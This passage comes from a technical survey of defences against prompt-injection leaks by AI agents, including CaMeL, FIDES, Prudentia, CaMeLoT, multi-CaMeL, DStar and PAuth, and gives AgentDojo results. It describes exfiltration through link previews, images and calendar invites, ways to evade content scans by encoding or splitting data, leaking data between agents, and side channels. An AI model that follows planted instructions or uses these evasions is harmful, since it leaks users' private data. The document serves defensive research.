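The service first has to know who the audience is. In a Slack channel, the membership list shows this, although someone who joins later can scroll back and read earlier messages. Alice's document service would have to rely on the client to declare the audience. The client could truthfully declare that the summary is for Priya and receive the file, and the agent could then read the planted email and write to Mallory instead. The service's check was correct when it was made, but nothing restricts the agent to the declared audience afterwards.

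One of Okta's own examples shows a related gap. Agents that used Anthropic's Slack MCP server could post a link with sensitive data in its address. Slack automatically fetched the link to show a preview, which sent the data to the server of an attacker who was not in the channel. If every member of the channel had been entitled to the data, an audience check would have allowed the read, and the preview would still have leaked it. The proposal therefore limits leaks to data the audience may already see, which would be a real gain in the finance channel, but it does not control where that data goes next.

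### Measures at the sink

#### Recipient limits

A mail service can refuse to send an agent's messages to anyone outside an approved list. This works however a message is worded, because the service doesn't need to examine the text. It no longer helps once Alice has a reason to put Mallory on the list.

The list also has to stay accurate. In a 2025 case that Okta recounts, Salesforce's agent platform allowed data to go to web domains on a trusted list. One domain had expired, and an attacker could buy it for $5. The platform's check then worked as intended and let the data through to the domain's new owner.

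A more basic problem is that a message can send data to parties other than its recipient. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that could send mail without approval only to the user's own inbox, about as strict as a recipient limit gets. The messages could contain images stored on outside websites. When the user opened a message, the mail program requested its images, and those requests could carry data to an attacker. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that work without a login, so one leaked link could expose a whole file.

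Data can also leak through sinks that don't look like messages, such as calendar events. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) reports that a planted calendar invitation made Google's Gemini assistant summarise a user's private meetings in the description of a new event, which the attacker could see in many company calendars. A limit on mail recipients would not have applied. A complete limit has to cover every write that an outsider can read, including calendar events and shared pages, and everything the provider's software later fetches or displays as a result. In these cases, Google and Microsoft ran both the agent and the service that leaked, and each still had such a gap.

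#### Content scanning

A provider can also scan the text sent to its tool. GitHub scans the inputs of calls to its remote MCP server when they involve public repositories. If it finds a secret, such as a password or access key, it blocks the call by default, though users can generally choose to let it proceed. When GitHub announced the feature, it planned to add support for private repositories later.

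This scan protects against a damaging kind of leak, and it suits credentials because many access keys have a recognisable format. GitHub's own, for instance, can begin with "ghp_". But the scan would not have stopped the May 2025 leak, because project names, a relocation plan and a salary do not look like keys. GitHub warns that the feature "won't stop non-secret data leaks".

A provider that holds the sensitive file could also compare outgoing text with it. Suppose the salary file contains the entry "Priya, 68,400". The table shows how the two kinds of scan would treat different messages.

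| Outgoing text | Scan for key formats | Scan for exact copies of the entry | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete access key | Blocks | Allows | A usable key |
| "Priya, 68,400" | Allows | Blocks | The salary |
| "Priya earns sixty-eight thousand four hundred" | Allows | Allows | The salary |
| "Priya earns a little under seventy thousand" | Allows | Allows | Roughly the salary |

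Both scans miss paraphrases because they compare strings of characters, and the same salary can be written in many ways. A language model could do fairly well at spotting any sentence about someone's pay, but it would also flag the survey figures that Alice is free to send.

An access key is different because it works only if the recipient gets every character right, so a paraphrase would make it useless. But an agent could still encode the key by spelling it backwards, or send it in two halves for the recipient to join. Check Point's researchers did something similar with ChatGPT when they split data that was too long for one entry and reassembled it on the other side. A scan can undo common encodings and examine several calls together, but an attacker can choose an encoding that the scan doesn't cover. Scanning therefore catches accidents and careless attacks, including many of the verbatim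 copies that Li and colleagues counted, but gives no guarantee against an attacker who knows how the scan works.

### Refusing a combination of grants

The measures so far apply to each service separately, but a shared authorization server can evaluate the grants together. For example, Okta's Cross-App Access moves consent for many applications to the employer's identity provider, the company that handles staff logins. If Alice's employer used it for both documents and mail, the identity provider could see that the same client had requested permission to read salary files and to send mail outside the company, and could refuse the second grant.

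*Trivial Trojans* (2025) shows how an agent connected to both a bank and a malicious weather server can steal banking data, and notes that users have no ready way to set boundaries between servers. A shared authorization server could forbid this pairing before the agent read anything. Blocking it would inconvenience few people, since few need an agent that combines banking with an unknown weather service.

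Such a rule controls which permissions an agent holds at the same time, not what it does with them. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes the danger as a sequence of individually authorized calls whose combined permissions exceed what any single policy was meant to grant. Refusing the combination prevents the sequence, but it also blocks every harmless use of the same permissions. Alice's request that the agent read the salary file and send Priya a summary would be blocked, because it needs permission both to read the file and to send the message.

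A prompt injection leak needs three capabilities, so the server has some choice about which to refuse. It could let the agent read the salary file and send mail but not read the inbox, so the stranger's email would never reach the model. Alice would have to look up Priya's message herself and paste in the relevant part, which is a modest inconvenience. This only works if the salary file and anything else the agent reads are also free of planted text.

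Letting Alice's client hold only one of the two permissions at a time also leaves a gap. The client can get the document permission, read the file, give the permission up and then ask for permission to send mail, with the salary figures still in its memory. To prevent this, the server would have to remember the earlier grant and refuse the new one for as long as the client might keep the data, and it has no way to find out when the client has deleted the data.

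The rule also covers only services that use the shared server. If Alice has connected the agent to a personal mail account as well, her employer's identity provider may not receive a request to grant that access, and the agent can send the summary from that account.

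## How do CaMeL and FIDES follow data from one tool to another?

Everything that moves between Alice's services passes through her client, including anything the agent sends from a personal mail account that her employer does not manage. The client can therefore label the salary file when the document service returns it, and check that label before sending any mail. The labels distinguish the two identical messages to Mallory about pay. The label on the range Alice typed allows anyone to read it, while the label on the range from the salary file allows only Alice and Priya, so the client can refuse to send the second message.

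Data is harder to follow through a language model than through an ordinary program. When a program adds two numbers, the software running it can record both inputs. A language model reads its whole context (the request, earlier messages and tool results) at once, and nobody can reliably work out which parts influenced a given sentence. Costa and colleagues therefore start from a cautious rule that gives whatever the model writes the combined label of everything in its context. Under this rule alone, one stranger's email would make all later output untrusted. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, can often prevent this by keeping such data away from the model that chooses the tool calls.

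### CaMeL: the plan comes before the data

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, uses two language models, following a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. For Alice's task, a simplified program might be:

```
email    = latest_email(sender="Priya", topic="pay review")
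salaries = read_file("salaries")
summary  = ask_isolated_model("Summarise the figures this email asks about",
                              email, salaries)
send_mail(to="Priya", body=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is conventional software, then runs the program and makes the tool calls. The planning model never reads the email or the file. The third line passes both to a second model, which has no tools. If the email contains a planted instruction and the second model follows it, the worst result is a wrong value for `summary`, because the instruction cannot add a line to the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that only the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions, determine which sequences of calls are possible.

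A fixed program can still do harm with bad data. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a program reads a chat channel, asks the isolated model for Bob's email address and sends a message to the address it returns. Anyone who can post in the channel can try to make the model return a different address. If that succeeds, the program sends the message to the wrong person while still following its plan.

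CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers. Values computed from other values inherit their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. One policy for a banking tool permits a password change only if the new password came from the user. A similar rule requiring a trusted recipient for messages would stop the message to the false Bob. In Alice's program, the sources of `summary` include the mail service, the document service and the isolated model. Its readers are Alice and Priya, so a reader policy would let the last line run.

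The drawback is that the planning model has to anticipate every case. It can write branches, such as "if the file is empty, tell Alice", but it cannot respond to anything it didn't plan for. It cannot write a program in advance for a request to do whatever an email asks, because the steps depend on what the email says. Peters-Gill and colleagues also had to add each tool's exact output format to its description, because a program that extracts a field from a result must name that field correctly before the result exists.

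### FIDES: a conversation with labels

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model work one step at a time, as most agents do. The client runs a loop:

1. It sends the conversation so far to the planning model, which replies with a tool call or a final answer.
2. It gives that reply the label of the conversation.
3. It checks a proposed tool call against the policy. If the call fails, the client refuses it and tells the model, which can try another way.
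4. If the call passes, the client makes it and labels the result:

label(result) = label(call) ⊕ label(arguments) ⊕ label(data the tool read).

5. It adds the result to the conversation and returns to step 1.

Here ⊕ is Denning's combining operator, applied to trust and readers separately.

Adding results directly to the conversation would make its label stricter with almost every email or file. FIDES first compares the result's label with the conversation's. If adding the result would make the conversation's label stricter, the client stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. It can do this field by field, so the model might read an email's date while the subject and body stay hidden. The model can use the name as an argument in a later call. The client then fills in the content, with its own label, before it checks the policy, so a call can include untrusted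 text even when the decision to make it is trusted.

When the model needs to use what is in a variable, it can open the variable, which adds the content to the conversation and tightens the conversation's label from then on. Or it can send the variable and a question to an isolated model without tools, and get the answer back as a new variable. The answer's label combines the conversation's label with those of all the variables in the question.

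The planning model can also require the isolated model to answer in a narrow format, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. Suppose a user asks the agent to look for a meeting request in the inbox and create the event if there is one. The isolated model answers "yes", the planning model reads that answer, and a further query extracts the date and guests into a variable for the calendar tool. FIDES records the format in the label, so a policy can permit a consequential action after a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text, because a single bit leaves little room for a planted instruction.

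However, the format labels do not track how much information several answers reveal together. Combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, although two answers can carry two bits. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 values, enough to narrow a salary between 0 and 200,000 to a range of about 200. A policy that relies on narrow formats to protect secrets would also have to count the questions asked.

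FIDES has two basic policies. The trusted-context rule checks integrity labels on consequential calls. In its strictest version, the decision to make the call and every argument must be trusted. A finer version requires this only of the decision and certain arguments, such as the recipient, so the body of a message can be untrusted. The reader rule checks a message's recipients against its confidentiality label.

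### Alice's task, with labels

The table follows Alice's request through FIDES, with the finer version of the trusted-context rule.

| Step | Trust | Readers | Where the client puts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's request | Trusted | Anyone | The conversation |
| Priya's email | Untrusted | Alice, Priya | Variable `email` |
| The salary file | Trusted | Alice, Priya | Variable `salaries` |
| Summary by the isolated model, from `email` and `salaries` | Untrusted | Alice, Priya | Variable `summary` |
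| Decision to send mail to Priya | Trusted | Anyone | Policy check |

The salary file comes from a trusted source, but it goes into a variable because of who is allowed to read it. When the model proposes to send `summary` to Priya, the conversation still contains only Alice's request and variable names. The call passes both rules because the decision and the recipient are trusted and Priya is allowed to read the summary.

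Now suppose the agent also finds the stranger's email and the planning model opens it. The conversation becomes untrusted, and the model may well follow the planted instruction and propose sending `summary` to Mallory. The call fails the trusted-context rule because the model proposed it after reading untrusted text, and it fails the reader rule because Mallory isn't allowed to read the summary. Neither check depends on recognising the attack or on how the agent words the message.

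### A blocked message to Priya

Labels can also stop the message that Alice wants. Suppose the agent searches the inbox by topic instead of by sender, gets both Priya's email and the stranger's, and passes both to the isolated model with the salary file. Costa and colleagues infer the readers of an email from its sender and recipients, so the stranger's email has the readers Alice and the stranger. The summary's readers are then

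{Alice, Priya} ∩ {Alice, Priya} ∩ {Alice, stranger} = {Alice}.

The reader rule blocks the message to Priya even if the summary contains nothing from the stranger's email. The stranger has failed to redirect the salary figures but has stopped Alice's work, and any junk mail on the same topic would also stop it.

One remedy is to estimate more accurately which inputs the model used. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for a smaller set of inputs that gives a similar answer, then has the model regenerate the answer from only those inputs. If the isolated model regenerated the summary without the stranger's email, Priya would again be allowed to read it. FIDES does not use this method.

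Costa and colleagues also tested a looser policy, which lets the agent send mail if the call passes either rule. Alice's message would then go out, because her own request led to the decision to write to Priya. In effect, a trusted decision declassifies the data. The drawback is that if the planning model included the hiring plan in the summary by mistake, the client would send that to Priya too.

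The tested version of the trusted-context rule was even looser, since it covered only the decision to make a call, not its arguments. Suppose Alice asks the agent to send the summary to the address given in the latest email about the pay review, and that email is from the stranger. The isolated model extracts Mallory's address into an untrusted variable. The rule allows the call because the decision to send still came from Alice. The finer version of the rule would block it because the recipient is untrusted.

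### Tests on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark in which scoped credentials stopped 11 attacks, simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, which are goals for an attacker, such as inviting someone to a Slack workspace. Costa and colleagues paired each user task with every injection task in the same environment. The planted text named the agent's tools.

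With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent without protection. FIDES with its policy checks switched off let 21 through, because the planning model could still open a variable and continue. A simpler defence, in which the model discards the tools it does not need before it starts, let 20 through. With policy checks on, no injection succeeded against either FIDES or the basic agent with labels and the same checks. The security therefore comes from the checks, and hiding data in variables keeps the agent useful while they are on.

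These counts include manual corrections by Costa and colleagues. AgentDojo's own scoring gave 160 successful attacks against the basic agent and 3 against FIDES with checks. The researchers removed attacks that the policy had blocked, and actions that the policy permits, such as adding a calendar event without guests. They also removed attacks that changed only the agent's wording, such as one that makes it praise a travel destination. Leaving these out is fair in a test of hijacked actions and leaks, but it means that "none" does not cover manipulated text.

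The table gives the percentage of user tasks that each agent completed with no attack present.

| Model and agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
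| o1, basic, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, basic, with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES, no checks | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 |
| o1, FIDES, with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the four suites, FIDES with checks had a task completion rate 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent with checks under GPT-4o, and 16 points higher under o1, a reasoning model. But its rate was 34 points lower than an unprotected agent's under GPT-4o and 23 points lower under o1. Costa and colleagues emphasise a gap of only 6.3 points, but that figure compares the two agents under o1 with policy checks off.

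Part of the loss comes from the design itself. Costa and colleagues found that the right calls depend on data the agent reads during the task in about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, for instance when the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file. Opening the file makes the conversation untrusted, and the policy then blocks payments, as intended. With o1, FIDES completed 56% of the banking tasks, which matches the share that does not depend on such data, so a better model could add little in banking without a looser policy or help from the user. In the workspace and travel suites, at least 90% of the tasks should be possible, so the main obstacle there was the model, which sometimes confused variable names or made unnecessary calls.

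Costa and colleagues also supplied the labels, since AgentDojo has none. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one injection task used it, so the labels fitted the attacks exactly. Real services would have to label data without knowing the attacks in advance. The test version of FIDES also created variables only for untrusted data, never for confidential data, and it did not enforce narrow answer formats. The results are therefore strong evidence about hijacked agents, provided the labels are right, but weaker evidence about how well reader sets would work for something like Alice's salary file.

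### Telling the agent about the rules

The planning model in FIDES does not receive the policies, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and then be unable to make the call it had planned. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES. Prudentia's planning model receives the policy for each tool and the current label of the conversation. Before opening a variable, it must explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

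Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which relabels it as trusted. Suppose an email gives the agent ten jobs, each needing a consequential call. If the agent opens the email without endorsement, the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can do all ten jobs without further questions. When no consequential call will follow, the agent can open the email without asking. Kolluri and colleagues left out the equivalent for confidentiality, a blanket permission to release private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation. So if Alice wanted to send the summary to her outside auditor and the policy check failed, she would approve that one message.

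They measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that an agent completes without asking for approval. They also counted the approval requests across all completed tasks, assuming users would approve each one.

| Model | Completed without approval, FIDES | Completed without approval, Prudentia | Requests, FIDES | Requests, Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 42.5% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 59.1% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
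| o4-mini | 53.2% | 59.4% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

The three reasoning models did better with Prudentia, while GPT-4o did worse. A basic GPT-5 agent completed 72.3% of the tasks, but only with a user approving every consequential call. With Prudentia, GPT-5 completed about as many with no approvals. Prudentia needs longer prompts and extra steps, and with GPT-4o a task cost around 4 to 6 US cents, roughly twice as much as with FIDES.

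No real users took part. To endorse an email safely, Alice would have to read all of it and notice any planted instruction. If she missed one, the client would treat the attacker's text as trusted, and the agent could act on it without another prompt. Approving each call separately is more tedious, but it at least shows her the recipient. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these prompts to future work.

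### Checking a plan before it runs

A CaMeL program can fail a policy check at its last line, after the agent has spent time and money on everything before it. The CaMeLoT system of Nikolaou and colleagues checks the whole program before the first call. It converts the program into a diagram of possible states, with a path for each branch, and marks which values come from untrusted sources. A model checker, a tool that searches all the paths through such a diagram, then tests rules such as

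AG(send direct message ⇒ recipient trusted),

where AG means "at every step on every path". If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path, and the planning model uses it to repair the program.

The method covers 22 of the 28 CaMeL security policies for the AgentDojo tools that change something. The other six depend on facts available only when the program runs. So do reader sets in general, which Nikolaou and colleagues leave to CaMeL. In Alice's case, CaMeLoT could confirm in advance that Priya's name came from Alice's request, but not that Priya will still be allowed to read the salary file when the message is sent.

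Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on the 97 user tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49 tasks. Both systems blocked the plan in 17 cases, so the policies stopped work that the user had asked for. In another 22 cases, the plan passed both systems' checks but did not complete the task. Stronger models would probably reduce these failures.

CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of calls, such as "isolate a computer only after a person approves". It caught all seven unsafe plans of this general kind, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the gap is expected. But rules about order matter when an agent works across several services, because the approval may come from one service and the action may happen at another.

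### Several agents

Labels help only while they stay attached to the data. Large tasks often involve several agents, with one agent calling others as tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues show how a label can get lost between agents, even when each one runs CaMeL correctly. They set up a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked the coordinator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

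The database agent returned its results to the coordinator as untrusted data, and neither agent's program changed. The coordinator then wrote the notification agent a message like "send this summary to Julie", with the summary included. The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction as part of that request and wrote a program that also sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask for, it is possible in any such hierarchy of two or more agents that includes a tool with untrusted output.

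Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into an instruction and data. The interpreter rejects the instruction if any of it came from a tool. The data keeps its tags and stays hidden from the receiving agent's planning model. The coordinator can then write "send the attached text to the attached recipient" without exposing that model to the text.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested multi-CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinator divides the work among specialised agents. They ran 949 combinations of task and attack on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, so the benchmark cannot show a benefit for that model. They warn that this result does not mean GPT-5.5 is immune, because other testers have found successful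 attacks on every frontier model they tried.

Most models completed far fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 fell from 86.6% without CaMeL to 66.0% with multi-CaMeL, and GPT-4.1 fell from 78.4% to 24.7%. Claude Fable 5 lost about 7 points on the 45 tasks it attempted, but it refused the other 52, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off all policies about data so that their choice of policies would not affect the results. The experiment shows that planted text did not change the agents' plans, but without those policies it didn't test whether reader sets would keep the applicants' details from the wrong people. The tags that multi-CaMeL passes between agents would allow such a check.

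### What the labels miss

Costa and colleagues prove that their labelled loop can enforce explicit secrecy. Take the calls an agent actually made, and let *g* be their combined effect on stored data. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two possible starting states that differ only in secret data. Explicit secrecy requires that

if public(*d*₁) = public(*d*₂), then public(*g*(*d*₁)) = public(*g*(*d*₂)).

If the agent makes the same calls, changing the salaries must not change anything an outsider can read. This rules out explicit flows, such as sending Mallory the salaries or a summary of them. The definition doesn't cover implicit flows, where an outsider learns something from the agent's choice of calls, because it holds the calls fixed.

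For example, Alice asks the agent to send Mallory, the recruiter, a public leaflet if anyone in the salary file earns more than 200,000. The leaflet comes from a website, so FIDES keeps it in a variable that anyone may read. The planning model asks the isolated model a yes-or-no question about the file, opens the answer and sends the leaflet. The leaflet passes the reader rule, and Alice's own request led to the decision. But if Mallory knows roughly what Alice asked for, Mallory can infer from the leaflet that somebody earns more than 200,000. If the planning model had written the message itself after opening the answer, the text would have inherited the salary file's readers, and the reader rule would have blocked it.

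Costa and colleagues accept this gap deliberately. To close it, the client would have to block almost every outgoing call after the agent had read something secret, and the agent could then complete few tasks. The gap is also less serious because an attacker cannot easily make the agent ask a revealing question if the attacker's text never reaches the planning model.

CaMeL has similar gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a program that fetches a web page a secret number of times, so that the website's log reveals the number. An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition reveals one bit per run. A program that takes longer for some secrets than for others can reveal them through timing, which explicit secrecy also leaves out. These are constructed examples, not attacks on a running system. The paper's suggested remedies, such as limiting loops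 and making every run take equally long, would slow the agent down or restrict what it can do.

Peters-Gill and colleagues report two further problems that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL. The first is that its tags can miss a dependency. Suppose a program sets the recipient to Priya and changes it to the auditor only if an email mentions an audit. If the email doesn't mention one, the recipient stays Priya and keeps its trusted tag, even though this result depends on the untrusted email. The flaw is in the interpreter, and a better interpreter could fix it. The second problem is that CaMeL retries after a failed run. Whether a policy stops a run can depend on secret data, so repeated attempts can gradually reveal that data.

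Both systems can still let a summary with wrong figures reach Priya if the isolated model reads the stranger's email together with the salary file. Requiring a trusted message body would prevent this but would also block every summary that draws on an outside email. The summary keeps its untrusted label, so the client could warn Alice before sending the message.

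## Could providers enforce the policy together?

CaMeL and FIDES protect Alice's salary file only if her client runs them. The document service can't check this, and a client infected with malware could ignore every label. To avoid relying on the client, providers would have to give each other evidence about where the contents of a call came from. The evidence could be a label that travels with the data, or a signed record of how each value was computed.

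### Labelled messages between machines

*Securing Distributed Systems with Information Flow Control* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and Mazières, 2008) presents DStar, a system that passes labelled messages between machines whose owners do not trust each other. Its running example is PayMaxx, a payroll website where a flaw had exposed 100,000 users' tax forms. A database holds the pay records, application code turns a record into a tax form, and a front-end server sends the form to the user's browser. DStar must keep each employee's form from reaching anyone else, even if the application code is malicious.

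A DStar label is a set of categories. Secrecy categories restrict who may receive a message, and integrity categories restrict who may have sent it. Information may flow from label L₁ to label L₂, written L₁ ⊑ L₂, if L₂ contains every secrecy category in L₁ and L₁ contains every integrity category in L₂. A message *M* can travel from sender *S* to receiver *R* only if

label(*S*) ⊑ label(*M*) ⊑ label(*R*).

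A program that owns a category may ignore that category's restriction. Without this exception, no secret data could leave the system. When a user logs in, the front-end server gains ownership of that user's secrecy category and can send the form to the user's browser. The application code does not own the category, so it can pass the form only to the front end.

On each machine, a program called an exporter handles all DStar traffic. The sender's exporter checks that label(*S*) ⊑ label(*M*), and the receiver's exporter checks that label(*M*) ⊑ label(*R*). Before secret data leaves a machine, the sender's exporter also requires signed certificates showing that the owner of each secrecy category trusts the receiver's exporter with that category. In the payroll example, these certificates expire after a few minutes, so an attacker who takes over a front-end server can reach only the data of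 that server's current and recent users.

Anyone whose data reaches a machine has to trust that machine's exporter and operating system. A compromised exporter can disclose or corrupt everything the machine sends or receives through DStar. The operating system has to stop other programs from bypassing the exporter. The research systems HiStar and Flume do this by tracking labels for every program. Linux doesn't track these labels, so DStar on Linux has to trust all the software on the machine. Certificates cannot fill this gap because, as Zeldovich and colleagues say of earlier certificate-based systems, a malicious program can always make its own credentials for contacting an accomplice's server.

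With DStar, the document service would give the salary file a secrecy category and release it only to a machine with a trusted exporter. That machine runs Alice's client and may be her own laptop, so the document provider would still have to trust the machine's operating system and an exporter of about 3,700 lines, but that is much less than trusting the whole agent. A hijacked agent could not then send the figures to Mallory. The mail service would need ownership of the category to deliver the summary, so the document provider would also have to trust the mail provider to deliver it only to Alice and Priya. Zeldovich and colleagues suggest that special hardware could verify what a machine is running. Without something like that, the document service would have to refuse to send the file to ordinary laptops.

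Labels would also spread too widely inside the agent, because a language model's output has to carry every label in its input, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes. If Alice's agent read the salary file and then the public survey, DStar would stop it from sending Mallory the survey figures. The payroll site reduces this problem by starting fresh programs for each request, but an agent with a long memory carries labels over from earlier requests.

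In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this spread in groups of agents that keep every label they encounter. They measured the share of tool calls that introduce a sensitive label or run under one. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, routing data through a central agent raised that share by about 5 percentage points over an ideal network of direct links. Dividing the work among more agents lowered the share but added links to monitor, from 10 among five fully connected agents to 190 among 20. Gregory and colleagues conclude that rearranging agents cannot prevent the loss without some declassification. The simulation used no language model, so it shows how labels spread under a cautious rule but gives little evidence of how much real work would stop.

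### PAuth: each server derives the call it should receive

Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth as a replacement for OAuth scopes. It needs no trusted exporter, and it treats the agent as an attacker, possibly controlled by malware. A server that has the user's task can work out which call the task requires and compare that call with the one it receives.

Suppose a user asks an agent to check the balance on a Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase account.

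1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it. Both banks receive the signed text and a description of the available tools.
2. Each bank's own language model translates the task into a short program. The model has no access to emails or web pages, so instructions planted there cannot reach it.
3. Conventional software cuts the program down to the parts that determine the call this bank should receive. Sharma and colleagues call the result a natural-language slice. Chase's slice looks roughly like this:

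```
let balance = Citi.getBalance(my_citi_card)
assert balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(my_chase_account, my_citi_card, balance / 4)
```

4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 in an envelope, a signed record that ties the number to the expression `Citi.getBalance(my_citi_card)`.
5. The agent calls Chase and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, and computes 1,200 / 4 = 300.

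| Call to Chase | What Chase does |
|---|---|
| Pay 300 to the Citi card | Accepts it |
| Pay 301 to the Citi card | Asks the user |
| Pay John instead | Asks the user |

The agent could justify a payment of 301 by claiming that the balance was 1,204, but it cannot produce Citi's signature on that number.

Envelopes can also form chains. In another example, server F returns 5, the agent adds 1 and sends 6 to server G, and G returns 17. The agent doubles 17, adds 100 and sends 134 to server H. G's envelope records that G produced 17 from an input equal to F's result plus 1. H can therefore confirm, without contacting F or G, that 2 × 17 + 100 = 134 and that the 17 came from the right computation.

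The earlier proof that a provider cannot separate allowed flows from forbidden ones assumed the provider receives only calls. PAuth also gives the provider the signed task. On Monday, Alice's task contains the survey range and Mallory's name, so the message matches the mail service's slice. On Tuesday, she signs no task that mentions Mallory, so the same message matches nothing and the mail service asks her about it. A hijacked agent might still replay Monday's authorised message on Tuesday, and Sharma and colleagues leave it to each server to keep sessions apart.

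Who checks the signatures also matters. In PAuth, the receiving server checks them. In *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), MCP servers sign their results much as PAuth's servers do, but the check runs inside the client just before it makes a call, so malware that controls the client could skip the check.

### How PAuth performed

Sharma and colleagues built the AuthBench benchmark from 95 AgentDojo tasks and five new shopping tasks. For each task, they replayed the correct calls, then issued adversarial calls that changed a sensitive value such as the amount or recipient, used a tool the task did not need, or skipped a condition. There were 634 adversarial calls in total.

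| Wording of the tasks | Tasks that passed without a prompt | Adversarial calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

"Blocked" means that the server asks the user for approval. A user who clicks "yes" without reading would let the attack through. The experiment had no human participants, so it did not measure how often this happens.

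The other 29 tasks left out details that the servers needed. One asked the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to the "necessary" channels, with the details in someone's message. The fully specified version gives Dora's name, her email address and two channels. In practice, the agent could look up such details, highlight them in a rewritten task and ask the user to sign it. If an attacker had planted a false address in the message, the user would have to spot it before signing.

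The perfect score against adversarial calls is unsurprising, because a server that compares values exactly will always detect the difference between 300 and 301. The real test was whether the models translated the tasks correctly. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no errors. GPT-4.1 did most of the translation, and three other models also made no mistakes on the subsets they tried. But the tasks were mostly unambiguous, and real requests will often be less clear. A mistranslation would usually cause an unnecessary prompt instead of a breach, because the server accepts only calls that match a rule.

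PAuth could spare users many approvals. Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five. It can also check amounts that were unknown when the user signed. In one shopping task, the agent must buy the cheapest item under 80 dollars. The bank accepts the payment only if the shop's signed records show an item within the limit and the payment equals the total in the cart.

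A signature proves where a value came from, which is not always enough. In a banking task, the user asks for a refund of the 10.00 that a friend has just sent. The bank's slice finds the first recent incoming payment of exactly 10.00 and permits a refund to its sender. If a stranger had also sent 10.00, the refund might go to the stranger even though every signature was valid.

### Alice's summary under PAuth

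Alice's task asks for text that a language model has yet to write. Her mail service would derive something like:

```
Mail.send("Priya", LLM(latest_email, salary_file))
```

The mail service can't predict what the model will write, so PAuth gives the second argument a placeholder that no actual text can match. The service therefore asks Alice to approve the message to Priya. If the agent is hijacked, the service also asks her about the message to Mallory, and she has to notice the difference.

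The agent could instead write the summary first and put it into a second task for Alice to sign, such as "Send Priya the following text". The mail service would then accept that exact text for Priya and nothing for Mallory. This improves on a "send mail" scope, but Alice still has to read the summary, as she would with a Rich Authorization Request that contained the whole message, because only she could notice if the stranger's email had made the model change a figure.

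Adding a reader set to each envelope would not solve this. The document service could sign a statement that only Alice and Priya may read the salary file, but the agent writes the summary and cannot sign for the summary's origin. To keep the chain of signatures intact, a party that the mail provider trusts would have to run the model. For instance, the document service could summarise its own file and sign the result, but it would need to read Priya's email to know which figures she asked about.

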